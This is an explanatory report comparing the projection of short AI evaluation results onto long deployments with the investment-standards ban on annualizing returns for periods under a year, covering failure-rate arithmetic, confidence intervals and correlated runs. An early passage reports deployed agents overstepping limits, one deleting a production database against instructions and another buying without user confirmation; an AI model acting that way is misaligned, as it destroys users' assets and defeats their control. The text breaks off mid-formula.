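# Projecting short AI evaluations onto long deployments, and the investment rule against annualizing less than a year

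## What a short measurement says and what a projection adds

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system an input and grades the output by a rule. Developers run evaluations before they release a system, and they and their customers use the scores to predict how it will behave in deployment. The test is usually much smaller than the deployment. A company might try a system on a few hundred tasks over a weekend and then let it serve customers for a year. Projecting the weekend's results onto the year requires a calculation and some assumptions, and the assumptions often go unstated.

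A similar problem arises in investment reporting, where a fund that earns 11% in one month can restate that as a very large yearly return. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code for reporting investment results, forbid this restatement for any period shorter than a year. Applying the rule to AI evaluation is an analogy, not established doctrine in either field. The analogy is worth testing because part of the arithmetic is the same. But AI evaluators also care about the expected number of failures, which does not compound.

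### Tasks, agents and deployment

The basic unit of an evaluation is the task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with fixed inputs and criteria for success. A task set is a collection of tasks with a common purpose, such as testing how a customer-support system handles refunds, cancellations and complaints. A run is one complete attempt by the system at one task. The same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so careful evaluators run each task several times.

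Many of the systems being tested are now agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them use tools (searching the web, editing files, querying a database), take in the results and act again over many turns. Graders have to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote. In Anthropic's example, an agent says at the end that it has booked a flight, and the grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

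*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists some systems that had looked capable in internal assessments but failed badly once deployed to real users. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These cases show that such failures happen but not how often, because working out a frequency also requires knowing how much work the systems did in total.

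### Window, exposure, rate and projection

This report uses four terms to separate what was measured from what was calculated. The window is the period or set of trials in which measurements were taken, such as January for the fund or 500 runs for an agent. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event of interest could have occurred, counted in tasks, conversation turns, hours or days. A rate is events divided by exposure, so 5 failures in 500 tasks is a rate of 1 per 100 tasks. A projection is a figure calculated from a measured rate and assumptions to cover exposure that nobody observed.

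Exposure, meaning how much a system is used, is easy to leave out. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system with more users has more chances to fail, so its operator will log more failures even if it is no less reliable than a rival. In automated driving, the paper's main case, US rules require companies to report crashes, but crash counts without mileage can't be used to rank one company's cars against another's. One study of Waymo's cars had mileage data, covering 7.14 million miles with no human driver, so it could compare their crash rates with estimates for human drivers. Lin and colleagues note that this comparison holds only for the places and driving conditions it matched.

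The projection also depends on the unit of exposure. Suppose those 500 tasks took the agent 50 hours. Its 5 failures are then 1 per 100 tasks and also 1 per 10 hours. If the agent next does 100 tasks that take an hour each, the rate per task projects 1 failure and the rate per hour projects 10. The 500 runs can't show which projection is right unless the tasks varied in length.

Even an ordinary test score can contain a small projection. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test but not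 on the wider population of questions, so a result showing that model A beats model B on the test may not support the same claim about questions outside it.

### The 11% January

To annualize a return is to restate a result from another period as the equivalent result for one year. The formula is

(1 + r)^(365/d) − 1

where r is the return over the window, written as a fraction, and d is the number of days in the window. The term 1 + r is the factor by which the money grew, and 365/d is how many windows of that length fit into a year. Raising the factor to that power compounds the gains, each one earning the next, and subtracting 1 turns the final factor back into a return.

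The Spaulding Group, a consultancy on investment performance, gives the example of a manager who earns 11% in January. January has 31 days, so annualizing the return means raising 1.11 to the power of 365/31, or about 11.77. The result is about 3.42, which is an annualized return of about 242%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the manager keeps earning 11% every 31 days for a year, which the Spaulding Group says most people would think highly unlikely.

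The exponent also magnifies small differences in the measured return. If the manager had earned 10% in January instead of 11%, the annualized figure would be about 207%, which is about 35 percentage points lower.

### The 99% agent

If an agent succeeds on 99% of tasks and each task is independent of the others, the expected number of failures in 100 tasks is 100 × 0.01, or 1. The chance that it completes all 100 without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A customer who hears "99%" and plans on 100 tasks without a failure will therefore be wrong about 63% of the time.

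Each task adds 0.01 to the expected number of failures, so doubling the number of tasks doubles the expected failures. A clean record requires success on every task, so each further task multiplies the chance of a clean record by 0.99, and that chance halves about every 69 tasks.

| Tasks | Expected failures | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
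| 500 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

(An expected count of 1 is an average. Over 100 tasks the agent has about a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more.)

The clean-record column uses the same formula as annualizing, a factor for one period raised to the number of periods, but the factor is 0.99 instead of 1.11, so the result shrinks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the same comparison in 2025, saying that a 1% error rate over a plan of 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*. Compounding magnifies small differences here too. Two agents with success rates of 99.5% and 98% could easily look alike on a short test, but their chances of completing 100 tasks without a failure are 61% and 13%.

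The expected count is much less sensitive to error in the estimated failure rate. If the true rate is double the estimate, the projected count is off by a factor of two, however large the exposure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) builds on this by sampling the same prompts many times, estimating the probability of an unsafe or otherwise failed response, and using that estimate to project how many failures to expect in sustained use. A short test is therefore safer for estimating roughly how many failures to plan for than for predicting whether there will be any.

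### What a simple projection assumes

Both calculations depend on three assumptions. One is that the process stays the same, so the fund keeps earning 11% a month and the agent keeps failing 1% of the time. For an agent, the process includes the language model, the surrounding software and the environment. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines its measurements for a fixed configuration of all three. If any of them changes, the old failure rate describes a system that is no longer running.

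Another assumption is that failures are independent, so whether an agent fails one task gives no information about whether it will fail the next. Suppose two agents both score 99%, but one fails at random, while the other always fails on one kind of task, which makes up a hundredth of the test, and never on anything else. Suppose also that each agent serves 100 customers, one for each kind of task, and every customer submits 100 tasks of that kind. With the randomly failing agent, about 37 customers see no failures. With the other agent, 99 customers see none and the last sees 100. The average is one failure per customer in both cases, because an expected count does not depend on independence. The chance of a clean record does depend on it, and assuming independence would put that chance at about 37% for the second agent's customers, when 99% of them see no failures. Princeton University's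 *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can target a fix at a fixed, identifiable set of failures, but not at failures that change from run to run.

The independence assumption was too pessimistic in that example, but it can also be too optimistic. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation and warns that responses may be correlated through shared model state or temporary server faults. A hundred failures from one bad hour on one server provide much less information than a hundred independent failures, so a margin of error calculated as if they were independent will be too narrow.

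The remaining assumption is that test conditions match those of use. Milletarì and Kundu show how much this can matter with an example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the 20% task makes up three-quarters of the work, the agent's overall success rate is 35%. If the proportions are reversed, the same agent succeeds 65% of the time. Running each task more often would neither reveal nor correct an unrepresentative task mix.

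Some methods state this assumption explicitly. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) starts its release procedure from a fixed "target deployment distribution", meaning the mix of inputs the system will meet after release. A developer with a new product has to guess that mix or use an older product's. The wording of requests and the format of data have to match too, not only the mix of subjects. Rabanser and colleagues test whether agents cope when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a database returns its columns in a different order. The Princeton comment reports that trivial rewording can make agents fail even where they handle real infrastructure faults well. It also quotes the definition of reliability that NIST has adopted, which is performance without failure "for a given time interval,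 under given conditions", so a figure such as "99% reliable" is incomplete without the interval and the conditions.

### More uses, longer tasks, later dates

The deployment horizon is the amount of future use that a projection has to cover. It can be long in three ways, which people tend to confuse.

A longer deployment can mean more uses. Evaluators might examine thousands of responses from a model that will go on to process billions of queries a day, as Anthropic's article *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes. There are far more queries, though each is no longer or harder than before. The research paper behind the article, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model that responds safely throughout a small beta test and then reveals dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. The projection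 fails here because the failure is rare. The test may never have included the kind of query that causes it, in which case the measured rate is zero and projects to zero failures at any volume.

A long deployment can mean longer tasks, as when an agent that does well on one-hour jobs gets a job that would take a week. Hassabis's 5,000-step example concerns this case, as does Anthropic's remark that an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound. Editing the wrong file in the first hour can spoil everything after it, though an agent may also notice an early mistake and repair it. The parts of a long task are therefore not independent trials, and researchers who study the problem use a hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task given no failure so far.

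It can also mean later dates, with the volume and length of tasks unchanged. Over time, the developer updates the model, a website that the agent relies on changes its layout, and customers find new things to ask for. Anthropic recommends turning tasks that an agent has mastered into a regression suite, a set of tests that the team runs continuously to catch drift. The compounding in the annualizing formula looks most like the arithmetic of longer tasks, but the doubt about annualizing January's return is mostly about later dates, because the market in June may be nothing like the market in January.

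A single deployment can involve more tasks, longer tasks and a longer period than the test did. Say a firm tests an agent in January on 500 one-hour tasks, then plans to give it 50,000 tasks over the year, some of them lasting days. If the firm ran 5,000 one-hour tasks in January instead, it would know the January failure rate for one-hour tasks much more precisely, but it would learn very little about failures on tasks that last days, or about failures in December.

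## Why investment standards forbid annualizing less than a year

CFA Institute, a not-for-profit association of investment professionals, publishes GIPS, which covers how a firm calculates its past returns and how it shows them to potential clients. The current text for firms is *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019), which the industry calls the 2020 edition because it took effect on 1 January 2020.

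A firm that claims to comply must apply the whole code to the entire firm, not just to one fund with good results, and it may not say that it complies "except for" some provision. Where a law conflicts with the standards, the firm follows the law and discloses the conflict. CFA Institute strongly recommends that firms hire an outside verifier but doesn't require it. The code is voluntary, but firms face commercial pressure to adopt it. By June 2019 CFA Institute had partner organizations in more than 40 countries and regions, and it describes compliance as a firm's "passport" for selling its services around the world.

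The code began as an attempt to make managers' performance comparable. In the Los Angeles Times' *Guidelines Help Evaluate Money Managers*, Katrina Sherrerd, who helped create the predecessor rules, dates the effort to 1986, when industry leaders began to focus on the countless ways of calculating a manager's performance. If each firm can choose its own method, a difference between two firms' reported results may come from the methods rather than the managers.

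### The provision and its history

Provision 2.A.12 of the 2020 edition reads, in full: "Returns for periods of less than one year must not be annualized." It makes no exception for records just short of a year, very safe assets, or figures qualified by a footnote.

The ban is older than GIPS, and its substance has stayed the same though its provision number has changed several times. The 1993 *Performance Presentation Standards* of the Association for Investment Management and Research (AIMR, now CFA Institute) contained it in nearly the same words. It was provision 5.A.3 in the first edition of GIPS, in 1999, which AIMR (2001) reproduced in a version for the United States and Canada. In the 2010 edition it was I.5.A.4, according to the Spaulding Group, the performance consultancy that gave the example of the 11% January.

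The 2020 edition has not been replaced. CFA Institute's *Archived Standards and Guidance* lists only the 1999, 2005 and 2010 editions as no longer in effect. More recent additions cover other topics. In July, CFA Institute (2026) reminded firms that guidance for outsourced chief investment officers, who provide both strategic advice and investment management, had taken effect on 31 December 2025. CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards 2025 Year in Review* (2026) highlights checklists, benchmark calculators and translations. The *GIPS Standards Regulatory Update* from NCREIF, a US association for real estate investment, lists projects on topics such as trade errors and after-tax performance, but none on annualizing. CFA Institute is still drafting documents, and its *Work in Process* shows one finalized in October 2026 and another open for comment until 15 December.

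### The official reason

CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020) explains the ban on annualizing returns for less than a year. Firms must report the performance of assets they actually managed. Annualizing a partial-year return extends it into months that haven't happened, so the result is "a simulated return and does not reflect the performance of actual assets".

The Handbook's worked example shows an easy mistake to make with spreadsheet software. A client puts $1,000,000 into a portfolio on 1 September 2020 and another $75,000 on 10 September. On 30 September the portfolio is worth $1,100,000, so it has gained $25,000 on the $1,075,000 paid in. The firm calculates a money-weighted return, which accounts for the size and timing of the client's payments. Excel's function for this, XIRR, gives 34.41%.

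That figure is an annual rate, because XIRR always annualizes. To get back to what happened in September, the firm has to reverse the step. There are 29 days between the first payment and the valuation, so the return for the period is

1.3441^(29/365) − 1 = 2.38%

A firm could break the rule by accident if it copied the cell into a report. The client would then see a return of 34.41% for a portfolio that had grown by 2.38%.

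CFA Institute's *Q & A Database* holds an archived question about a firm that opened on 1 March 1998 and reported its results by calendar year. Its balanced composite had returned 14.6% by 31 December. (A composite is a group of portfolios that a firm manages to the same strategy, and its return is the average of their returns, weighted by size.) The firm wanted to annualize the ten-month return, which gives about 17.8% (1.146 raised to the power of 12/10), and present that as its return for 1998. The answer prohibited this and required the firm to state clearly that the 14.6% covered only 1 March to 31 December.

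This ruling was in effect from March 2006 to October 2012. It may have been archived without any change in CFA Institute's position, since the database notes that many old answers moved into the *GIPS Handbook* (2012). CFA Institute published the Handbook in November 2012, which is consistent with this explanation.

The official reason is that an annualized figure is a projection rather than actual performance, regardless of how accurate it is. If the 1998 firm had also been open in January and February and had earned exactly enough to reach 17.8%, the projection would have been correct, but it would still have been a projection. The same concern underlies other rules in the code. Firms may not link actual performance to historical theoretical performance, and they may not combine composites into a simulated strategy and present it as a composite.

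The code is more lenient about some hypothetical figures. For example, a firm that borrows to invest may show what the portfolio would have returned without the borrowing, as long as it labels the figure as supplemental information. Provision 2.A.12 has no such allowance for annualized part-years, and the Handbook gives no reason for the difference. One possible reason, which CFA Institute doesn't offer, is that a label does little to change the impression of a reader who sees 34% first.

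### Is an annualized return a forecast or a speed?

The Spaulding Group gives two reasons of its own, which it calls ethical and conceptual. The ethical reason is that a firm that is supposed to present actual performance shouldn't project a return, especially one that few people would expect the manager to sustain. The objection to projecting is close to the official reason. Doubt about whether the return will last can't justify a blanket ban by itself, because a fund of short-term government bills that earns 0.3% in a month could easily earn about 3.7% over the year.

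The conceptual reason is that an annualized return is an average, specifically a geometric mean. It is the constant yearly return that would compound to the total growth over the period. In an example from CFA Institute's Handbook, a portfolio returned 7.55% in total over four years, so its annualized return is 1.0755^(1/4) − 1, or 1.84%. The Spaulding Group argues that an annual average makes no sense without at least one full year to average over, and a 31-day January is only 0.08 of a year.

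An obvious objection to the rule is that an annualized return is a speed, which can be measured in less than a year. A car that covers a mile in one minute is travelling at 60 miles an hour, even if it stops before the hour is up. By the same logic, 34.41% a year is the speed at which the September portfolio was growing. It passes the same test as the four-year figure, since compounding it over 29 days gives back 2.38%. Anyone who knows the dates can convert either percentage into the other, so in a sense they hold the same information.

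The objection is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't help the firm in the archived question, which wanted to list 17.8% for 1998 among returns that clients had actually earned in whole calendar years. Readers would have taken the figure as the return for the whole year, and no client of the firm earned 17.8% in 1998. So the official reason is strongest where an annualized part-year sits beside full-year returns, as it would in the normal layout of a GIPS report. It is weaker where everyone understands the figure as a rate rather than a return earned over a full year.

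### Volatility, seasons and the choice of period

Three more arguments support the ban, though the Handbook's discussion of the provision mentions none of them.

The most important reason is volatility. Suppose a fund's monthly returns average 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, roughly what is common for stock funds. About two months in three then fall between −3.4% and 4.6%. If every month is average, the fund returns about 7.4% over a year. If the months are independent, good and bad ones partly cancel, and about two years in three fall between −7% and 22%. But annualizing a single month at the bottom of the ordinary monthly range gives −34%, and annualizing one at the top gives 72%. Both figures are far outside the fund's normal range for a year, because annualizing assumes that one month's luck repeats twelve times.

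Seasonal risks can make an annualized return misleading even when returns look steady. Some funds hold catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens, often a hurricane. The Atlantic hurricane season runs from June to November, so a fund that reports from January to May has collected five months of interest with almost no exposure to hurricanes. Annualizing its return would project that interest over the whole year but leave out the losses that hurricanes might cause. Averaging the returns of a hundred such funds over the same five months wouldn't remove the error, because they would all have missed the hurricane season.

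Annualizing also exaggerates the benefit of picking a favorable period. If the stock fund's manager could pick the best of twelve months, its return would typically be about 7%, which annualizes to around 128%. The 1993 standards stopped managers from choosing by requiring annual returns for every year "to avoid selectivity in time periods presented", and they banned annualizing two sentences later in the same provision. The ban alone would still let a manager report a hand-picked month, but the reported 7% would flatter the manager much less than 128% would.

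### Where the line falls

The rule has a sharp cutoff at one year, and it's fair to ask whether anything important changes there. The table compares the two Handbook examples and the 1998 composite with two imaginary funds that each earned 10%, one over 364 days and the other over 366. The exponent is the power to which the formula raises the fund's growth.

| Window | Return over the window | Exponent | Annualized return | Allowed? |
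|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 2.38% | 12.59 | 34.41% | No |
| 10 months | 14.6% | 1.2 | 17.8% | No |
| 364 days | 10% | 1.003 | 10.03% | No |
| 366 days | 10% | 0.997 | 9.97% | Yes |
| 4 years | 7.55% | 0.25 | 1.84% | Yes |

The one-year cutoff is close to arbitrary as a measure of evidence. A 366-day record is hardly better evidence than a 364-day one, and the rule forbids a harmless adjustment of 0.03 percentage points as well as one that turns 2.38% into 34.41%. A year of returns also doesn't show that a manager is skilled. If a manager really does beat the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 6 points from year to year, it would take about 36 years for that average to stand two standard errors above zero, the usual rough test for ruling out luck. The rule therefore allows managers to annualize a thirteen-month return even though it is almost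 worthless as evidence of skill.

However, the formula magnifies a result, and any luck in it, only when the record is shorter than a year, because the exponent is then greater than 1. For longer records the exponent is less than 1, and the formula shrinks both. An annual figure based on at least a year of results summarizes months that took place, while one based on a shorter record includes months that hadn't happened. On this view, a year matters only because investors think in years. If they thought in months, the same reasoning would forbid restating a good week's return as a monthly one.

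A verifier can check a fixed one-year minimum from the dates alone. A more flexible rule could do better in individual cases. It might let a Treasury bill fund annualize after three months and make a technology fund wait five years. But someone would have to decide which funds were steady enough, and the firm selling the fund would make that decision first. The fixed minimum also seems to do little harm when it gets a case wrong, because a client who has the partial return and its dates can annualize it in a few seconds.

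### What the ban leaves open

If a composite's first period is shorter than a year, the 2020 edition requires the firm to report the return from the start date to the end of that period without annualizing it. The same rule applies to the final partial year of a composite that closes mid-year. Firms must label every period clearly. CFA Institute's Handbook adds that a firm less than twelve months old may claim compliance and show its record since inception, again without annualizing. The code also recommends showing monthly and quarterly returns.

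For records longer than twelve months, the code encourages annualizing, and requires it for money-weighted returns since inception, so that clients can compare returns over different periods. A client can't easily compare 40% over five years with 22% over three, but the annualized figures, 7.0% and 6.9%, show that the two funds grew at nearly the same rate.

The code also requires firms to annualize volatility, using much more than a year of data. Where monthly returns exist, a firm reports the three-year standard deviation, calculated from 36 monthly returns and annualized. Firms usually annualize it by multiplying the monthly standard deviation by the square root of 12, which assumes that one month's return is unrelated to the next. If a composite is otherwise old enough to need this figure but has fewer than 36 monthly returns, the firm must disclose that the figure is missing. With this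 rule, CFA Institute sets a minimum amount of data, which the ban on annualizing returns isn't meant to do.

The ban also leaves open whether financial firms may publish forecasts. The NCREIF update describes a proposal from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, to let brokers present projected performance and targeted returns under certain conditions. A forecast under its own heading, with its assumptions stated, differs from a one-month return that has been annualized and listed among past results.

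### Money market yields and quarterly GDP

Official bodies do annualize short periods in other settings. Two well-known US figures are published as annual rates, although one is based on seven days and the other on three months.

A money market fund is a mutual fund that holds very short-term debt, such as Treasury bills, and people use it much as they use a savings account. Form N-1A, the form on which mutual funds register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out how to calculate its seven-day yield. The fund takes the income on one share over seven days, after expenses, divides it by the share's value at the start and multiplies by 365/7. If a fund earns 0.08% in a week, its yield is

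0.0008 × 365/7 = 4.17%

The form also allows an "effective yield", which assumes that investors reinvest the income. It uses the compounding formula, which in this example gives 1.0008^(365/7) − 1, or 4.26%.

This is acceptable for several reasons. The figure covers only income and leaves out gains and losses on the fund's holdings, which are the most volatile part of an ordinary return. GIPS, by contrast, requires total returns, which include both. The income changes slowly from week to week because it comes from interest on many loans. The SEC prescribes the length of the window and, in the registration form, its end date, so a fund can't choose its best week. Savers also want to compare the fund with a bank account, and banks quote interest by the year too.

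The yield can still mislead someone who uses it to project a year's income. SEC rules limit the average maturity of a money market fund's holdings to 60 days. Next week's income is therefore easy to predict, but next year's is not, because the fund will have replaced most of its holdings by then at whatever rates the market offers. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve cut its target for short-term interest rates from between 1.5% and 1.75% to between 0% and 0.25%. A saver who saw a yield of around 1.5% in February and expected it to last a year would have been earning far less by the summer.

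The other problem is that a seven-day yield measures a fund's steady income and omits the rare losses that savers most need to worry about. Money market funds try to keep the value of a share at exactly $1.00, and nearly always succeed. But in September 2008, shares in the Reserve Primary Fund, which had lent to the failed bank Lehman Brothers, fell to 97 cents. A 3% loss wipes out many months of income, and no calculation from an earlier week's income could have predicted it.

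The second figure is economic growth. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes quarterly growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, at a seasonally adjusted annual rate. It adjusts GDP for inflation and for seasonal patterns such as Christmas shopping, divides one quarter's GDP by the previous quarter's, and raises the ratio to the fourth power. Growth of 0.5% in a quarter becomes an annual rate of 2.0%. The annual rate lets readers compare growth over a quarter with growth over a year or a decade.

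BEA's annualized quarterly GDP figure is openly a measure of the current pace of growth. BEA publishes it every quarter, good or bad, so it doesn't select favorable periods. Seasonal adjustment removes the problem seen with the catastrophe bond fund, at least for patterns that recur every year. Yearly GDP figures also come out later, so nobody needs to use the annualized quarter in their place.

But the fourth power magnifies errors and shocks, as it does for funds. If BEA revises a quarter's growth from 0.5% to 0.6%, the headline rate rises from 2.0% to 2.4%. In September 2020, during the pandemic, BEA estimated that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 31.4% in the second quarter. Many readers thought the economy had shrunk by nearly a third, when it had shrunk by about 9% from the previous quarter. GDP then grew at an annual rate of 33.4% in the third quarter, which looks like a full recovery,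 but the actual rise was about 7.5% and left GDP roughly 2% below its first-quarter level. BEA first estimated that GDP fell 3.5% in 2020 as a whole. Statisticians in Britain and the euro area avoid some of this confusion by reporting the plain quarterly change in their headlines.

Both figures remain in use because an outside body fixes the method and the window, and because regular users know that the figures show the current pace. The arithmetic behind the 2020 figures was as sound as in a normal quarter. The figures misled people because a lockdown is the sort of quarter that won't repeat four times, and because the headlines reached readers who didn't know the convention.

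### Which reasons apply to AI tests

The official reason applies to AI with little change. The firm that saw 5 failures in 500 tasks in January plans to give its agent 50,000 tasks over the year. At the same rate, it would have 500 failures, but it has observed only 5 of them. Listing 500 in a column of measured results would repeat the mistake of putting 17.8% in the row for 1998.

AI developers have good reason not to copy the investment rule as it stands. A GIPS report is a record of the past, and clients can draw their own conclusions from it. An AI developer usually runs a test because it has to decide about future use. It needs an estimate for 50,000 tasks to judge whether running that many is acceptable, or how many staff it needs to clean up after the agent. If reports couldn't include projections, people would still make them informally, and nobody could check their assumptions.

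The argument from magnification applies to some AI projections much more than to others. An expected count of failures scales linearly, like the SEC's simple yield, while the chance of no failures compounds, like the effective yield. The two methods give nearly the same answer for a money market fund because weekly income is tiny. They diverge over thousands of tasks, and projecting the chance of no failures calls for the caution that investment firms use.

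Choosing a flattering period is easier in AI than in finance, because a developer can run the same test ten times in an afternoon, while a fund manager can only pick from the months on record. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, independently of the others. Its score will vary by about 3 points from one attempt to the next, and the best of ten attempts will typically be close to 95%. A developer who reports only that attempt has cut the apparent failure rate roughly in half before making any projection. Counting every attempt would be the equivalent of the 1993 rule that a firm must show every year.

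Repetition also has an honest use, and this is the biggest difference between the two fields. A fund has only one history, so investors have to wait to learn more about how a strategy performs. A minimum period is therefore at least a crude stand-in for a minimum amount of evidence. In AI testing, the amount of evidence doesn't depend on time in this way. A developer could run 10,000 tasks over a weekend for a customer who will submit 10 a day, or 3,650 in a year. The test would last less than 1% as long as the deployment but include almost three times as many tasks. A rule against annualizing less than a year of AI testing would exclude this result but allow one from a customer who had tried a single task a week for thirteen months.

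A developer also has some control over whether the process stays the same, because it can keep one version of a model in service for months, whereas a fund manager can't stop the market from changing. Success in investing also tends to fade, because other investors copy a profitable strategy until it stops being profitable. Most AI tasks don't have this problem. For example, an agent that files invoices correctly doesn't make invoices harder to file. Misuse is an exception, because attackers study a system's defences and share whatever gets past them. A low rate of successful attacks in the week of release may therefore be as hard to sustain as an 11% return in January.

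Running a test many times in parallel can't sample a different time of year. The same is true of investment accounts. A composite may contain a hundred client accounts that all follow one strategy. Together they show very precisely how the strategy did in January, but nobody would count them as a hundred months of experience, because they all went through the same January. Ten thousand runs over one weekend in January likewise share that weekend's conditions. If the agent does bookkeeping and the customer's difficult work arrives with the tax returns in April, the test has the same gap as the catastrophe bond fund's record from January to May.

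## Counting how much evidence a short test contains

Ten thousand runs over a January weekend can measure January's failure rate, but they provide no evidence about April. The precision of the measurement depends on the number of failures and the number of independent chances to fail. Repeating the same tasks adds fewer of those chances than the number of runs suggests.

### Choosing what to count

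The unit of exposure should match the way failures arise. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give examples from safety engineering. For a computer that continuously controls a dangerous process, the right measure is a failure rate per hour. An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor sits idle almost all the time, so the right measure is the chance that it fails when it is needed. An aircraft's flight controls are most likely to cause an accident at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

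Testing an AI agent involves a similar choice of what to count. If the agent misreads a customer's first message and sends ten wrong replies because of that, counting turns gives ten failures for one mistake, so the conversation is the better unit. Turns are a suitable unit for failures that can arise independently in any reply.

The failures need a consistent unit too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, illustrates this with US police reports for 2022. They cover about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Vehicles travelled 3.2 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company that counts its own crashed cars has to compare its rate with the 3.3. If it used the 1.9, its cars would look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as they are.

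### An interval around a measured rate

An agent that fails 5 of 500 tasks has a measured failure rate of 1%, but its true rate could easily be half or double that. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If the test were repeated many times with independent trials, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The "exact" method rules out true failure rates that would make the observed result surprising. A test of 500 tasks would produce five or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 2.3%, and five or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.3%. The interval therefore runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. Over 50,000 tasks, the projection of 500 failures becomes a range from about 160 to 1,160.

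Textbooks also give a shortcut, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured failure rate and n the number of trials, but the exact method is safer when failures are few. For 5 failures in 500 trials, the shortcut gives 0.1% to 1.9%, which is too low at both ends. After a test with no failures, it gives 0% ± 0%, as if the test had proved that the system never fails.

*PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, shows how wide these intervals can be. Human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6% with an exact interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. Claude, one of the models tested, failed 3 of 90 cases, a rate of 3.3%, but its interval runs from 0.7% to 9.4%. Models failed 6 of 72 cases under one setup and 1 of 72 under another, and even this sixfold difference was not statistically significant.

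The precision of a measured failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures observed. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on driverless cars, gives the 95% margin of error for rare failures as roughly 1.96/√x of the measured rate, where x is the number of failures. Getting within 20% takes about 96 failures, whether they come from a thousand trials or a billion. A more reliable system therefore needs a longer test to reach the same precision.

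### When a test finds no failures

Many safety tests find no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically turn up none, and that "zero is not a rate". Such a test gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

The limit is easy to derive. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

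(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (It is slightly too high for tiny tests. Ten clean trials give an exact bound of 26%, not 30%.)

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
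|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A developer whose model passes 1,000 trials without a failure can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the likely rate, and the model might be perfect. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the bound above 1 in 100,000.

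The bound also can't rank two models that both pass. After 2,000 clean runs each, both have an upper limit of 0.15%, even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other. Predicting failures that no test has yet produced requires further assumptions about how rare failures relate to common ones.

How much evidence a clean test provides depends on the harm rate the evaluator is worried about. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. By the rule of three, a model that refuses all 520 has a harm rate below about 0.6%. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a fix has halved the rate. If the fix would have cut it from 1% to 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds that the fix worked by about 14. If it would have cut the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, because a model with either rate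 would probably pass. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Why repeated runs add less than they seem to

All these calculations assume independent trials, but evaluators often break that assumption by running each task many times. An agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, because some tasks are harder than others. A second run on the same task therefore adds less information about other tasks than a run on a new task.

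The size of the loss depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between runs of the same task. ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, and the rest comes from the agent's inconsistency on any one task. Rerunning an old task is as informative as running a new one when ρ is 0, but adds no information when ρ is 1, because every rerun repeats the first result.

With m runs per task, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

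1 + (m − 1)ρ

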